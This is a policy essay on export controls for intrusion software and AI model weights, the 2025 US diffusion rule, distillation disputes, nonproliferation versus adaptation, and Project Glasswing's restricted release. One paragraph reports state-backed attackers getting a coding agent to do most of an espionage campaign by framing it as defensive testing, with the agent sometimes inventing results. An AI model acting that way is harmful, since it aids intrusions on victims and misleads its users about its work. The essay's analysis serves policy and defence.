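The United States had already tried to restrict encryption software on its own in the 1990s, when it classified strong encryption as a munition and limited exports to keep adversaries from obtaining secure communications. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, judge that the controls failed. Academics published the methods, programmers distributed the software freely, and companies lobbied against the restrictions. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

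Encryption was easier to define than intrusion software because officials could use key length, a rough measure of how hard a code is to break. But a precise definition did not stop people from copying encryption software. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software avoids having to police such copying by exempting public-domain tools, which leaves the tools that are easiest to get uncontrolled.

The remaining encryption controls closely resemble the 2021 rule, in that both cover a broad category but allow most of the trade. When BIS drafted its 2015 rule, many encryption products were still on the American control list, with registration and review requirements, but most qualified for a licence exception.

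### What a definition by function leaves out

A penetration tester and a criminal can run the same program. They differ in whether the computer's owner agreed to it, which examining the program cannot reveal. The 2013 drafters tried to separate attackers from defenders by describing software. Later negotiators had to add exemptions based on who receives the information, what they intend to do with it and whether the owner has given permission. The control now relies mostly on these exemptions to distinguish harmful exports from useful ones.

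Control lists often start out too broad, and a measurable threshold can sometimes narrow them. The Wassenaar entry on drones once covered any that could fly autonomously or beyond the operator's sight, including many commercial models. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2017 briefing, members narrowed it to drones that can fly for more than an hour, or for at least half an hour if they can also handle winds of 25 knots. No similar threshold separates a defender's exploit from an attacker's, because a good penetration test needs exploits that work.

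Adding required functions to a definition can help when the dangerous product performs an unusual combination of them. Alongside intrusion software, the members listed systems for monitoring internet traffic, but only those that perform a series of functions on a national-scale network, including searching for named individuals and mapping their contacts. BIS received far fewer comments on that entry. Few companies need such a system to protect their own network, whereas almost any company might want to test its defences.

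A control on AI models that can find security flaws faces the same difficulty, because defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them. China proposed one in October 2026. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes a draft list that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and varying it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The thresholds and named targets make this ban more specific than the 2013 definition. But the draft would also require a licence for some AI technology that helps find vulnerabilities, and defenders use such technology as much as attackers do.

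## The 2025 US rule on model weights, and what it left open

In January 2025, the United States put the weights of general-purpose AI models on a control list for the first time. It defined them by the computing power used to train them, whereas the Wassenaar members had defined intrusion software by its function. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, dealt mostly with chips but also created a classification for model weights, 4E091.

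### What classification 4E091 covered

Classification 4E091 covered the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. "Parameters" meant every value that a model learns in training. The operation count included later training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), but not collecting and preparing the data. An exporter needed a licence to send the parameters to any foreign country, unless an exception applied.

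The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled the weights because they are the scarce part of a model. Developers often publish a model's design, or rivals work it out, but without trained weights the model produces nonsense. Producing those weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Having the file also makes it easier to remove the developer's safeguards. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains the weights and could then permanently use all of the model's capabilities.

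This argument was about capabilities. American intelligence agencies had judged that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS described a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives protocols and troubleshooting advice to people who could not otherwise make a weapon of mass destruction. But the definition of 4E091 includes none of these capabilities, so Gupta and Reddie's criticism of compute thresholds applies to it too.

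BIS defended compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance because models of the same design generally perform better when developers train them with more of it. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they could know in advance whether the rule would apply. BIS promised to consider better measures if they became available.

BIS seems to have based the 10²⁶ threshold as much on which models the government could still hold back as on how dangerous they were. It acknowledged that smaller models had already shown worrying capabilities, but left them out because data centres around the world already held copies and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation, at 10²⁶ operations, to make it significantly easier to develop weapons and carry out attacks. In Toner's terms, BIS justified the control partly with a fixed-capability target,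 preventing terrorists from getting help with weapons, but designed it for a frontier target.

### Where the weights could go

The rule divided the world into three groups of countries.

| Countries | Weights under 4E091 | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for companies from the United States or a partner country | Generally no licence for the same companies, if they certified that they would follow the rules |
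| Most other countries | Licence normally refused to local companies; American and partner companies could store weights there under security conditions | Licences up to a national limit, with more for approved data centres |
| Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

The national limit on chips was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Approved data-centre operators could have more, but BIS set their allowance to keep them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

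The US rule also covered models made abroad. Suppose a French company trained a model in France with 10²⁶ operations, on Nvidia servers that were themselves under American export control. Because of the servers, the rule applied to the model's weights. The company could send them to a Japanese firm without a licence, but it would need a licence from BIS to send them to an Indian firm, and BIS would normally refuse. Retraining the model on uncontrolled chips would not have changed this.

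The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country, so an Indian engineer permanently employed at an American laboratory could access a model's weights without the laboratory needing a licence. The June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models, by contrast, applied to foreign nationals inside the United States.

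### Security conditions for weights held abroad

An American company that wanted to give customers in Brazil or India quick answers could keep a model there without a licence if the data centre met the security conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulatory text, contains the full conditions.

The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The operator had to vet anyone who could enter unescorted and turn away people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country.

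Further conditions dealt with theft over a network. The weights had to be stored on machines that no other organisation used. The operator had to cap the data rate of every connection that gave access to the weights at the level its legitimate use required. If a thief could still have copied the weights out within six months at that rate, the connection had to go through a narrow, well-defined API.

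A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills one terabyte, and copying it within six months requires a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second. A popular chatbot sends out far more text than that, so it would have needed the narrow API. The operator also had to secure the API against "model extraction attacks". These conditions did not cover who could buy access to the model or what customers could do with its answers.

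The security conditions, due to apply from January 2026, could have made theft much harder, but only for copies kept abroad under the exception. A thief might prefer to attack the developer's own data centre in the United States, where the rule required nothing because no export takes place.

### The exemption for published weights

A developer that published its weights needed no licence. BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for the time being. Small companies and independent researchers could build on them, and outsiders could study their dangers and develop defences. The most advanced open-weight models were also less capable than the best closed ones, and BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

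Companies could also train a published model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training stayed within 2×10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

Closed models weaker than the best published model were also exempt, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model when they could download a better one. If training a model as capable as the best published one would take *N* operations, closed models trained with fewer than *N* needed no licence. The effective threshold was therefore 10²⁶ operations or *N*, whichever was higher.

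*N* made no difference in January 2025. But if a company had later published a model that would take 3×10²⁶ operations to match, every closed model trained with between 10²⁶ and 3×10²⁶ operations would have come off the control list. The company's nationality did not matter, so a Chinese developer could have lifted controls on American models by publishing a strong enough model.

This exemption is the closest the rule came to measuring what a model can do. To find *N*, the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to decide which published model was the most capable, using a combination of widely used benchmarks, though exporters could also classify their own models. But the benchmarks measured general ability, and the rule converted the result back into a number of operations. That number also falls as training methods improve, so the exemption would have shrunk over time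 even though the published model remained just as easy to download.

Exempting published weights produced the same odd result as the 2015 draft on intrusion software. A developer needed a licence to give its weights to one company in Poland but could publish them to the whole world without one. Few developers of expensive closed models would have published their weights to avoid the rule, since they make their money by selling access. The developers most likely to publish were those with the least to lose, including companies trying to catch up.

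### Objections and the end of the rule

The loudest objections were about chips. Nvidia argued that the rule would not improve American security and would weaken the country's market position. The European Commission objected to restrictions on some of the European Union's members. Ten of the 27 were on the partner list, while the rest, including Poland and Austria, were grouped with most of the world.

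BIS had partly anticipated these complaints. It acknowledged that people outside the United States needed large numbers of chips to benefit fully from AI, and that American developers might have to build data centres abroad to keep their lead. It also offered to double a country's chip limit if its government gave suitable security assurances. But it maintained that sending advanced models to any country, even an ally with strong export controls, raised the risk of theft.

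In May 2025, days before most of the duties were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal repeal came only with the chip rule of November 2026, so 4E091, the control on model weights, stayed in the regulations for a year and a half without anyone having to comply with it. There is therefore no evidence of how well it would have worked or how many licences companies would have sought.

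The government kept its powers when it dropped the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to control dual-use technology in two ways (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The department can add an item to the control list, as it did with 4E091. It can also use "catch-all" controls, which apply to unlisted American items based on who will receive them or what the recipient will do with them. BIS could therefore restrict a model again without restoring the classification, and in June 2026 it did so by letter.

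The Act is broad, but it also directs officials to consider whether foreign countries are developing the same emerging technology, how a proposed control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would fail on these grounds, and thinks this is why agencies had imposed so few. The existing ones covered narrow kinds of closed software. She still wants officials to keep reviewing the question, because the answer could change as AI develops. The 10²⁶ threshold can be seen as an attempt to meet these criteria, since BIS excluded every model that foreigners could already get elsewhere.

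### When a model's answer is an export

The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an API. BIS counted this as an advantage because foreigners could keep using the most advanced models while the weights stayed somewhere secure. But people can do harm with a model without its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the attackers got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the attackers had to check the model's work because it sometimes invented results.

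Export law may already apply to some of the output a foreign user gets from a model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues this under both the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use items, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), through which the State Department controls weapons and the technical data needed to make them. Both define controlled information by its content, regardless of whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it.

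Suppose a user in an embargoed country asks an American chatbot for code to guide a missile, and the chatbot supplies code that works. ITAR treats information needed to develop a missile as technical data, so sending it abroad requires a licence. The company might argue that its model learned everything from public sources, and that neither set of rules covers public information. But the model may have combined scattered facts into a design that nobody had published, and sending that design to one user does not publish it.

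BIS's advisory opinions on remote software do not answer this question, because they assume no controlled technology is transferred. In this example, the model stays on the company's servers, but the user receives the guidance code.

It is less obvious who the exporter is. When an engineer emails a drawing abroad, the engineer or the employer is responsible. Just Security argues that with a closed model, the exporter should be the company that built the model and gave the user access, because it chooses the safeguards and can screen customers. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government need not prove intent or carelessness, and a company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

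In their defence, the companies could compare a chatbot to design software, whose maker is not usually thought to export the drawings that customers produce with it. The comparison is weaker when the model, rather than the customer, supplies most of the expertise, as in the missile example. Neither BIS nor the State Department had given authoritative guidance on the question when the article appeared.

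The Law Reform Institute, which produced the article, tested whether the problem is real. It worked with a specialist who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under ITAR. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around the safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon. The institute did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, and it kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, so the result is hard to verify. The test is reasonable evidence that models give answers that should worry an export lawyer, but not that the answers would help anyone build a weapon.

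Even a company that accepted this reading of the law would struggle to obey it. Classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and whether it can be shared depends on the recipient. A Canadian in Canada may be allowed to receive it without a licence, while a Russian in Russia may not be allowed to receive it. A chatbot has to answer within seconds and can't reliably tell who is asking. Refusing every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing or other controlled fields would be safer, but it would make the model useless to many legitimate engineers and students, who could switch to a Chinese model.

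The article proposes concentrating on the most sensitive technologies and considering whether foreign models give the same answers. It does not require perfection, since users can get around safety filters. Internal versions of a model may be more capable than the public one and have fewer safeguards, so a foreign engineer who uses them could receive a deemed export. The article therefore recommends the kind of plan for employees that universities and defence companies already use, with staff screening and logs of who asked the model for what.

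These measures would make export law workable for some answers but would leave out many dangerous ones. They would not cover an American who plans an attack at home, or dangerous instructions that are already public. They also fit the espionage campaign poorly, because the attackers mainly wanted the model to do work for them. Some of the code it wrote might have been controlled, but much of its work was searching networks and sorting stolen data.

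### Distillation and the dispute with Chinese developers

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. In the classic version, the teacher gives each possible next token *y* a probability *p*(*y*), and the student gives it *q*(*y*). Training adjusts the student to minimize −Σ *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*), which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Customers of a closed model usually see only the text of its answers, not these probabilities. They can still collect many answers and fine-tune the student to produce similar ones. If the answers include worked reasoning, the student can learn both the solution to a problem and how to approach it.

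DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how well distillation can work. It fine-tuned smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. Nobody objected, because DeepSeek owned R1. But the smaller models were already competent, and distillation would have done much less for a developer that had no good model to start from.

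Classification 4E091 would not have covered a typical distilled model. The rule counted the operations used to train the student model, but not those used to collect its training data. A company could have trained a student with 10²⁵ operations on answers from a teacher trained with 10²⁶, and the student would have needed no licence. Controls on outputs don't help much either. A few hundred thousand answers can together pass on a valuable skill, even though each may be an ordinary solution to a mathematics problem and not controlled information.

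American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, called the evidence substantial. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still doing it. The same month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's answers to train competing models.

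DeepSeek's researchers had responded to the earlier accusation in September 2025, denying that R1 learned to reason by copying OpenAI's answers. They said its base model had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contain text written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since people often post chatbot answers online. It would explain why a model occasionally sounds like a competitor's product, but it does not address Anthropic's later claim about thousands of false accounts.

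Most of the public evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic used internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms to link the accounts to particular companies, but outsiders cannot examine the underlying records. Even complete records would show only what the customers asked, not how much the answers improved the models they trained. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. That is less than 1% of the total and far fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in its own experiment, though a careful selection could still be useful. The accusations that developers collected answers on a large scale are fairly credible, but much less evidence supports the claim that Chinese models owe their abilities mainly to distillation.

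The clearest response in early 2026 came from the developers. Anthropic said it had built tools to detect question patterns typical of distillation, tightened checks on the kinds of accounts the campaigns had exploited, and shared technical details with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Such checks are hard to get right, because a company testing a new product may also send a model thousands of similar questions. A developer trying to distill a model can also spread its requests over many accounts or buy access through a reseller.

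Anthropic also used the episode to argue for limits on chips, because training a student model on millions of answers takes computing power. BIS can also restrict sales of chips and other American items to a named company. That would punish a developer for distilling a model, but it would not by itself close the accounts the developer uses to query the model, as long as BIS does not treat ordinary use of a model over the internet as an export.

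## The proposal to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and the case for adaptation instead

Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists looks more achievable than keeping it from Chinese developers or state-backed hackers, because terrorist groups mostly lack the engineers, money and data centres that the other two have. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for doing it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

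Their wider strategy relies on deterring rival powers. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. Terrorists and small pariah states, which they call rogue actors, are less predictable, so the strategy for them is to limit what they can do. They give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin with limited expertise and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far more harm with step-by-step help from an AI model.

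### Chips, weights and safeguards

The plan has three parts, which the authors call compute security, information security and AI security.

Compute security means knowing where every advanced chip is. A company that sells high-end chips would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Sellers with a good record might not need licences, but they would have to report every resale or move. States would hire more inspectors to visit data centres and compare the chips there with the declared inventory. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, officials would check that it was out of use.

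Manufacturers would also add checks to the firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals take to travel between it and several known points. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from that point. A chip in the wrong country could shut itself down. Chips could also stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed a cryptographic permission. In the proposal, these features are expected to reduce smuggling but not to end it.

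The proposal calls for information security good enough to protect model weights and research ideas from a well-funded terrorist organisation, or from an employee who leaks for ideological reasons. It does not aim to stop the most capable states, on the grounds that doing so could take years and would push out the many Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. Companies would restrict access to the weights to staff who need it, and would run programmes to spot disloyal insiders. Governments would require penetration tests, share intelligence on hackers' methods and let companies vet applicants more thoroughly than the law now allows.

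The authors worry more about model weights being published than about a rival power stealing them, because terrorists can download published weights. They suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain level of skill, such as that of an expert virologist. But they report that some models without safeguards already beat experts on virology benchmarks in early 2025, so a ban based on those benchmarks would have applied immediately.

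AI security covers models that people can already use. Developers would train a model to refuse requests for help with terrorism, and they would filter users' questions and the model's answers. They would also add "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal processing relates to weapons. Developers would verify customers' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get answers that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test the safeguards because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is secret.

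Under the proposal, governments would not license models, because good practice changes too quickly for officials to specify it. Instead, a developer would be presumed partly liable if someone used its model to cause severe harm. But none of these safeguards works once the weights are published.

### The comparison with weapons materials

Each part of the proposal is justified by comparison to an existing control on weapons of mass destruction. States track enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons, and under the proposal they would also track AI chips. Governments keep weapon designs secret, and companies would do the same with model weights. Firms that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous pathogens, and AI developers would similarly screen requests to their models.

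The most important comparison Hendrycks and colleagues make is between AI chips and uranium. Like Sastry and colleagues, they stress that few companies can make advanced chips. They add that more computing power produces a more capable model, much as more fissile material produces a bigger explosion, and cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. This is a good reason to control chips if the aim is to limit who can build the best models, but a weaker one if the aim is to stop terrorists, because the compute needed for any given ability falls several-fold a year.

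According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, AI increasingly resembles malware more than uranium because it is hard to contain and easy to adapt. On that view, governments should concentrate on monitoring and securing the cloud services and APIs through which people use models. This would work poorly for a downloaded model, which needs no cloud service, unless the defences also covered the systems an attacker might target.

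The proposal predicts that rival powers will cooperate because none of them gains from a well-armed terrorist group. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms while competing with them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons. The proposal suggests that Beijing might treat advanced chips like fissile material if Washington did.

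The shared interest is real, but hard to separate from the competition over chips. The proposal's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends chips on to China, not to terrorists, so China would have reason to see chip tracking as aimed at itself. A ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist might be an easier place to start, though the burden would be greater for developers that rely on publishing their models.

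### Toner's objection and the adaptation buffer

Toner singles out this proposal as an unusually clear statement of the view she opposes. She accepts its premises that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, that society cannot yet reliably stop them, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or millions. But she disagrees that preventing access is the only answer.

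Her argument rests on the falling cost of any fixed capability. She writes that a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. Keeping it from terrorists therefore requires surveillance that grows more intrusive every year and still misses more. She concludes that, since the capability will eventually spread, governments should put most of their effort into preparing for that.

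The *adaptation buffer* is the time available to prepare, from when a frontier model shows that a dangerous capability is possible until that capability is widely available. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner offers some examples of what to do with it, while stressing that she is an expert in neither field. In cybersecurity, governments could teach the operators of critical infrastructure about the coming threats and help them change their practices. They could encourage companies to build the best models into widely used defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. In biosecurity, she suggests:

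- screening orders for synthetic DNA and other key materials;
- developing broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine, and the capacity to produce treatments quickly;
- stockpiling protective equipment such as masks;
- expanding systems that detect outbreaks.

She accepts some restrictions. She values the current practice of developers keeping their newest models private, with open equivalents following months or years later, and she would support limited efforts to lengthen the gap. Better forecasting also helps because it lets defenders start sooner. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was close to being able to give that help.

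Toner admits that adaptation may fail. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she is pessimistic about society's chances. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer in which to adapt. She has less confidence in adaptation as a response to loss of control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

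The two sides often disagree less than they seem to. When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, she finds that many want to delay the publication of new capabilities by a year or two, and worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorists. But she reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to deny access indefinitely.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

A year before this exchange, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) described what adaptation would consist of. Lennart Heim co-wrote both that paper and the one on governing computing power discussed earlier, so it is possible to support both chip controls and adaptation.

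They trace harm from AI through a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm, which then has wider effects. Controls on models target development and spread. Adaptation takes both as given and targets the later steps. It makes dangerous use less likely (avoidance), makes it less likely to succeed (defence) or limits the damage when it does (remedy).

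For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance might mean international agreements that help police find and prosecute the attackers. Defence could include AI tools that find and patch flaws, and networks for operators to warn each other. As a remedy, hospitals could install backup power and cities could rehearse restarting the grid.

In this framework, the expected loss is roughly *n* × *p* × *d*, where *n* is the expected number of attempts, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the average damage from a success. Halving all three cuts the expected loss to an eighth, so several modest measures can together reduce it substantially. For a pandemic, however, *d* may be so large that even an eighth of the original expected loss is intolerable.

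Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, which involves assessing risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and checking whether they worked. Societies often adapt slowly; they took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Adapting to AI also requires many organisations to understand the problem, and institutions that can act on it, while the technology changes quickly.

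### The cost of restricting access

Kapoor and Narayanan compare the drawbacks of the two approaches in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before any harm has happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on publishing the weights of a virologist model would restrict developers, instead of terrorists, before any harm had happened. It might also bypass normal lawmaking, depending on who imposed it.

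They argue that such interventions also have serious drawbacks. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military confrontation. Other digital technologies with dangerous uses will follow AI, so governments that restrict AI may claim the same powers over them. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first version of a US Senate bill would have criminalised putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

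Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restrictions are brittle. A single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat them, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences. When worms began spreading across the internet and causing billions of dollars in damage, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and patched faster. Nobody restricted access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

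Their case that resilience costs less is plausible, but they don't estimate the cost of either approach. Resilience spares AI companies the expense, but hospitals, utilities and taxpayers have to pay for it. It also needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the authors say the American government does badly. They think this is why politicians are tempted by restrictions, which the president can often impose alone. But the same weakness is a problem for their own proposal, because the government may never carry it out.

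### Harms that defenders may not be able to stop

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate the case for adaptation and reply that it depends on whether a technology favours attackers or defenders. They would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders. If it favours attackers, they would restrict it when the harm could be catastrophic, and they consider restriction debatable when the harm stays local. They think the risks of engineered pathogens and of attacks on critical infrastructure both justify restriction.

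A pathogen multiplies while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Infrastructure suffers from *patch lag*, the delay between the release of a fix and its installation. Operators often cannot stop a power plant to update its software. Some machines only work with particular old programs, and some programs come from companies that no longer exist. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, but software that is updated frequently, such as the Chrome browser, is in a better position.

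Delays in patching are good evidence that defenders can know about a flaw, have the fix and still be exposed for years. The argument about pathogens is weaker, since several of Toner's measures, such as DNA screening and masks, do not require a cure. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that earlier software for finding flaws helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to the systems they were testing.

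Even where defence against a capability is hopeless, denying people access to it may not work permanently. If the capability will become cheap anyway, the lack of a defence is a reason to delay its spread as long as possible and to expect serious harm afterwards.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately created an adaptation buffer. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would keep a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and give it to selected defenders. Anthropic judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Among other flaws, the model had found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

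The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It expected such capabilities to spread soon to developers who might not release them safely.

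Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, states that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and it published figures for each stage of that work.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
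| Flaws that the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Those that human experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Those that the experts confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers asked to receive some of the reported flaws before anyone had checked them. If the experts' results hold for the flaws they didn't check, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports across all severities, or about 6%.

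Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it odd that so few flaws had patches and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic answers the second objection with the industry's custom of waiting 90 days before describing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch, so that users can update. This is a sensible reason, though outsiders cannot check the claims in the meantime.

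The number of patches is low partly because many of the 90-day periods were still running, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. By contrast, companies that used a weaker public model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. There seem to be too few people who can check and fix flaws, especially in software that volunteers maintain.

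### What defenders can do in four to seven months

The case of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model published for anyone to download, suggests that a buffer may last four to seven months. Suppose a defender finds a serious flaw in an industrial control program one month into the buffer. Writing the patch takes two weeks, the average that Anthropic reports for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. The patch is ready a month and a half into the buffer, and each operator then installs it at its next scheduled update.

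The update schedule matters most. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations patched their industrial systems monthly or more often. In most sectors, organisations patched quarterly or less often. If operators update every *T* months, on dates spread evenly through the year, the share protected by the end of a buffer of *B* months is (*B* − 1.5) ÷ *T*, capped at 100%.

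| How often operators update | Protected after 4 months | Protected after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 100% | 100% |
| Every three months | 83% | 100% |
| Once a year | 21% | 46% |
| Never, because nobody supports the software | 0% | 0% |

A buffer of this length therefore gives a well-run operator enough time to fix one flaw, but it leaves most of the slowest operators exposed. Fixing thousands of flaws is harder. By 22 May, 45 days after the launch, Anthropic had reported 530 of the roughly 3,900 serious open-source flaws it expected to confirm. Even if it sent all 530 reports within those 45 days, reporting the rest at the same pace would take another nine months, not counting the time needed to write and install the remaining patches. More staff or better tools could shorten this.

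Releasing a patch also creates a danger, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the disclosure. According to figures that IAPS cites, the average time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. These averages cover only flaws for which someone produced an exploit, so they exaggerate the danger of a typical flaw. Still, an operator that updates every three months may be exposed to the worst flaws for weeks, even while attackers have only older AI models.

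Toner does not estimate how long it would take to stockpile protective equipment. If a government wanted 700 million masks, factories would have to make 175 million a month beyond ordinary demand to finish in four months, or 100 million a month to finish in seven. Unlike a patch that is still being tested, a half-finished stockpile already protects people. Masks are also useful against many airborne diseases, so governments can start buying them before any model shows a dangerous capability.

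### How the restricted release changed the argument

Project Glasswing gave both sides some support. A developer had kept a dangerous capability from most people, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted, but only temporarily and voluntarily, to give defenders time. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient, since open-weight models are only months behind. The slow patching fits the warning about patch lag, and it also shows how much work defenders have to do during a buffer period. The debate turned to who should get early access and whether they could use it.

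Ee and Kraprayoon, who proposed a similar coalition of developers and software companies in 2025, argue in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that access alone is not enough. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which buys time but does not vaccinate anyone. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

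Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools that a water utility or hospital can use, and send engineers to install them. One existing American programme of this kind, worth more than $40 million, aims to build tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals' computer systems. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that a buffer has drawbacks. It delays the benefits of new models, makes developers' claims harder to verify, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

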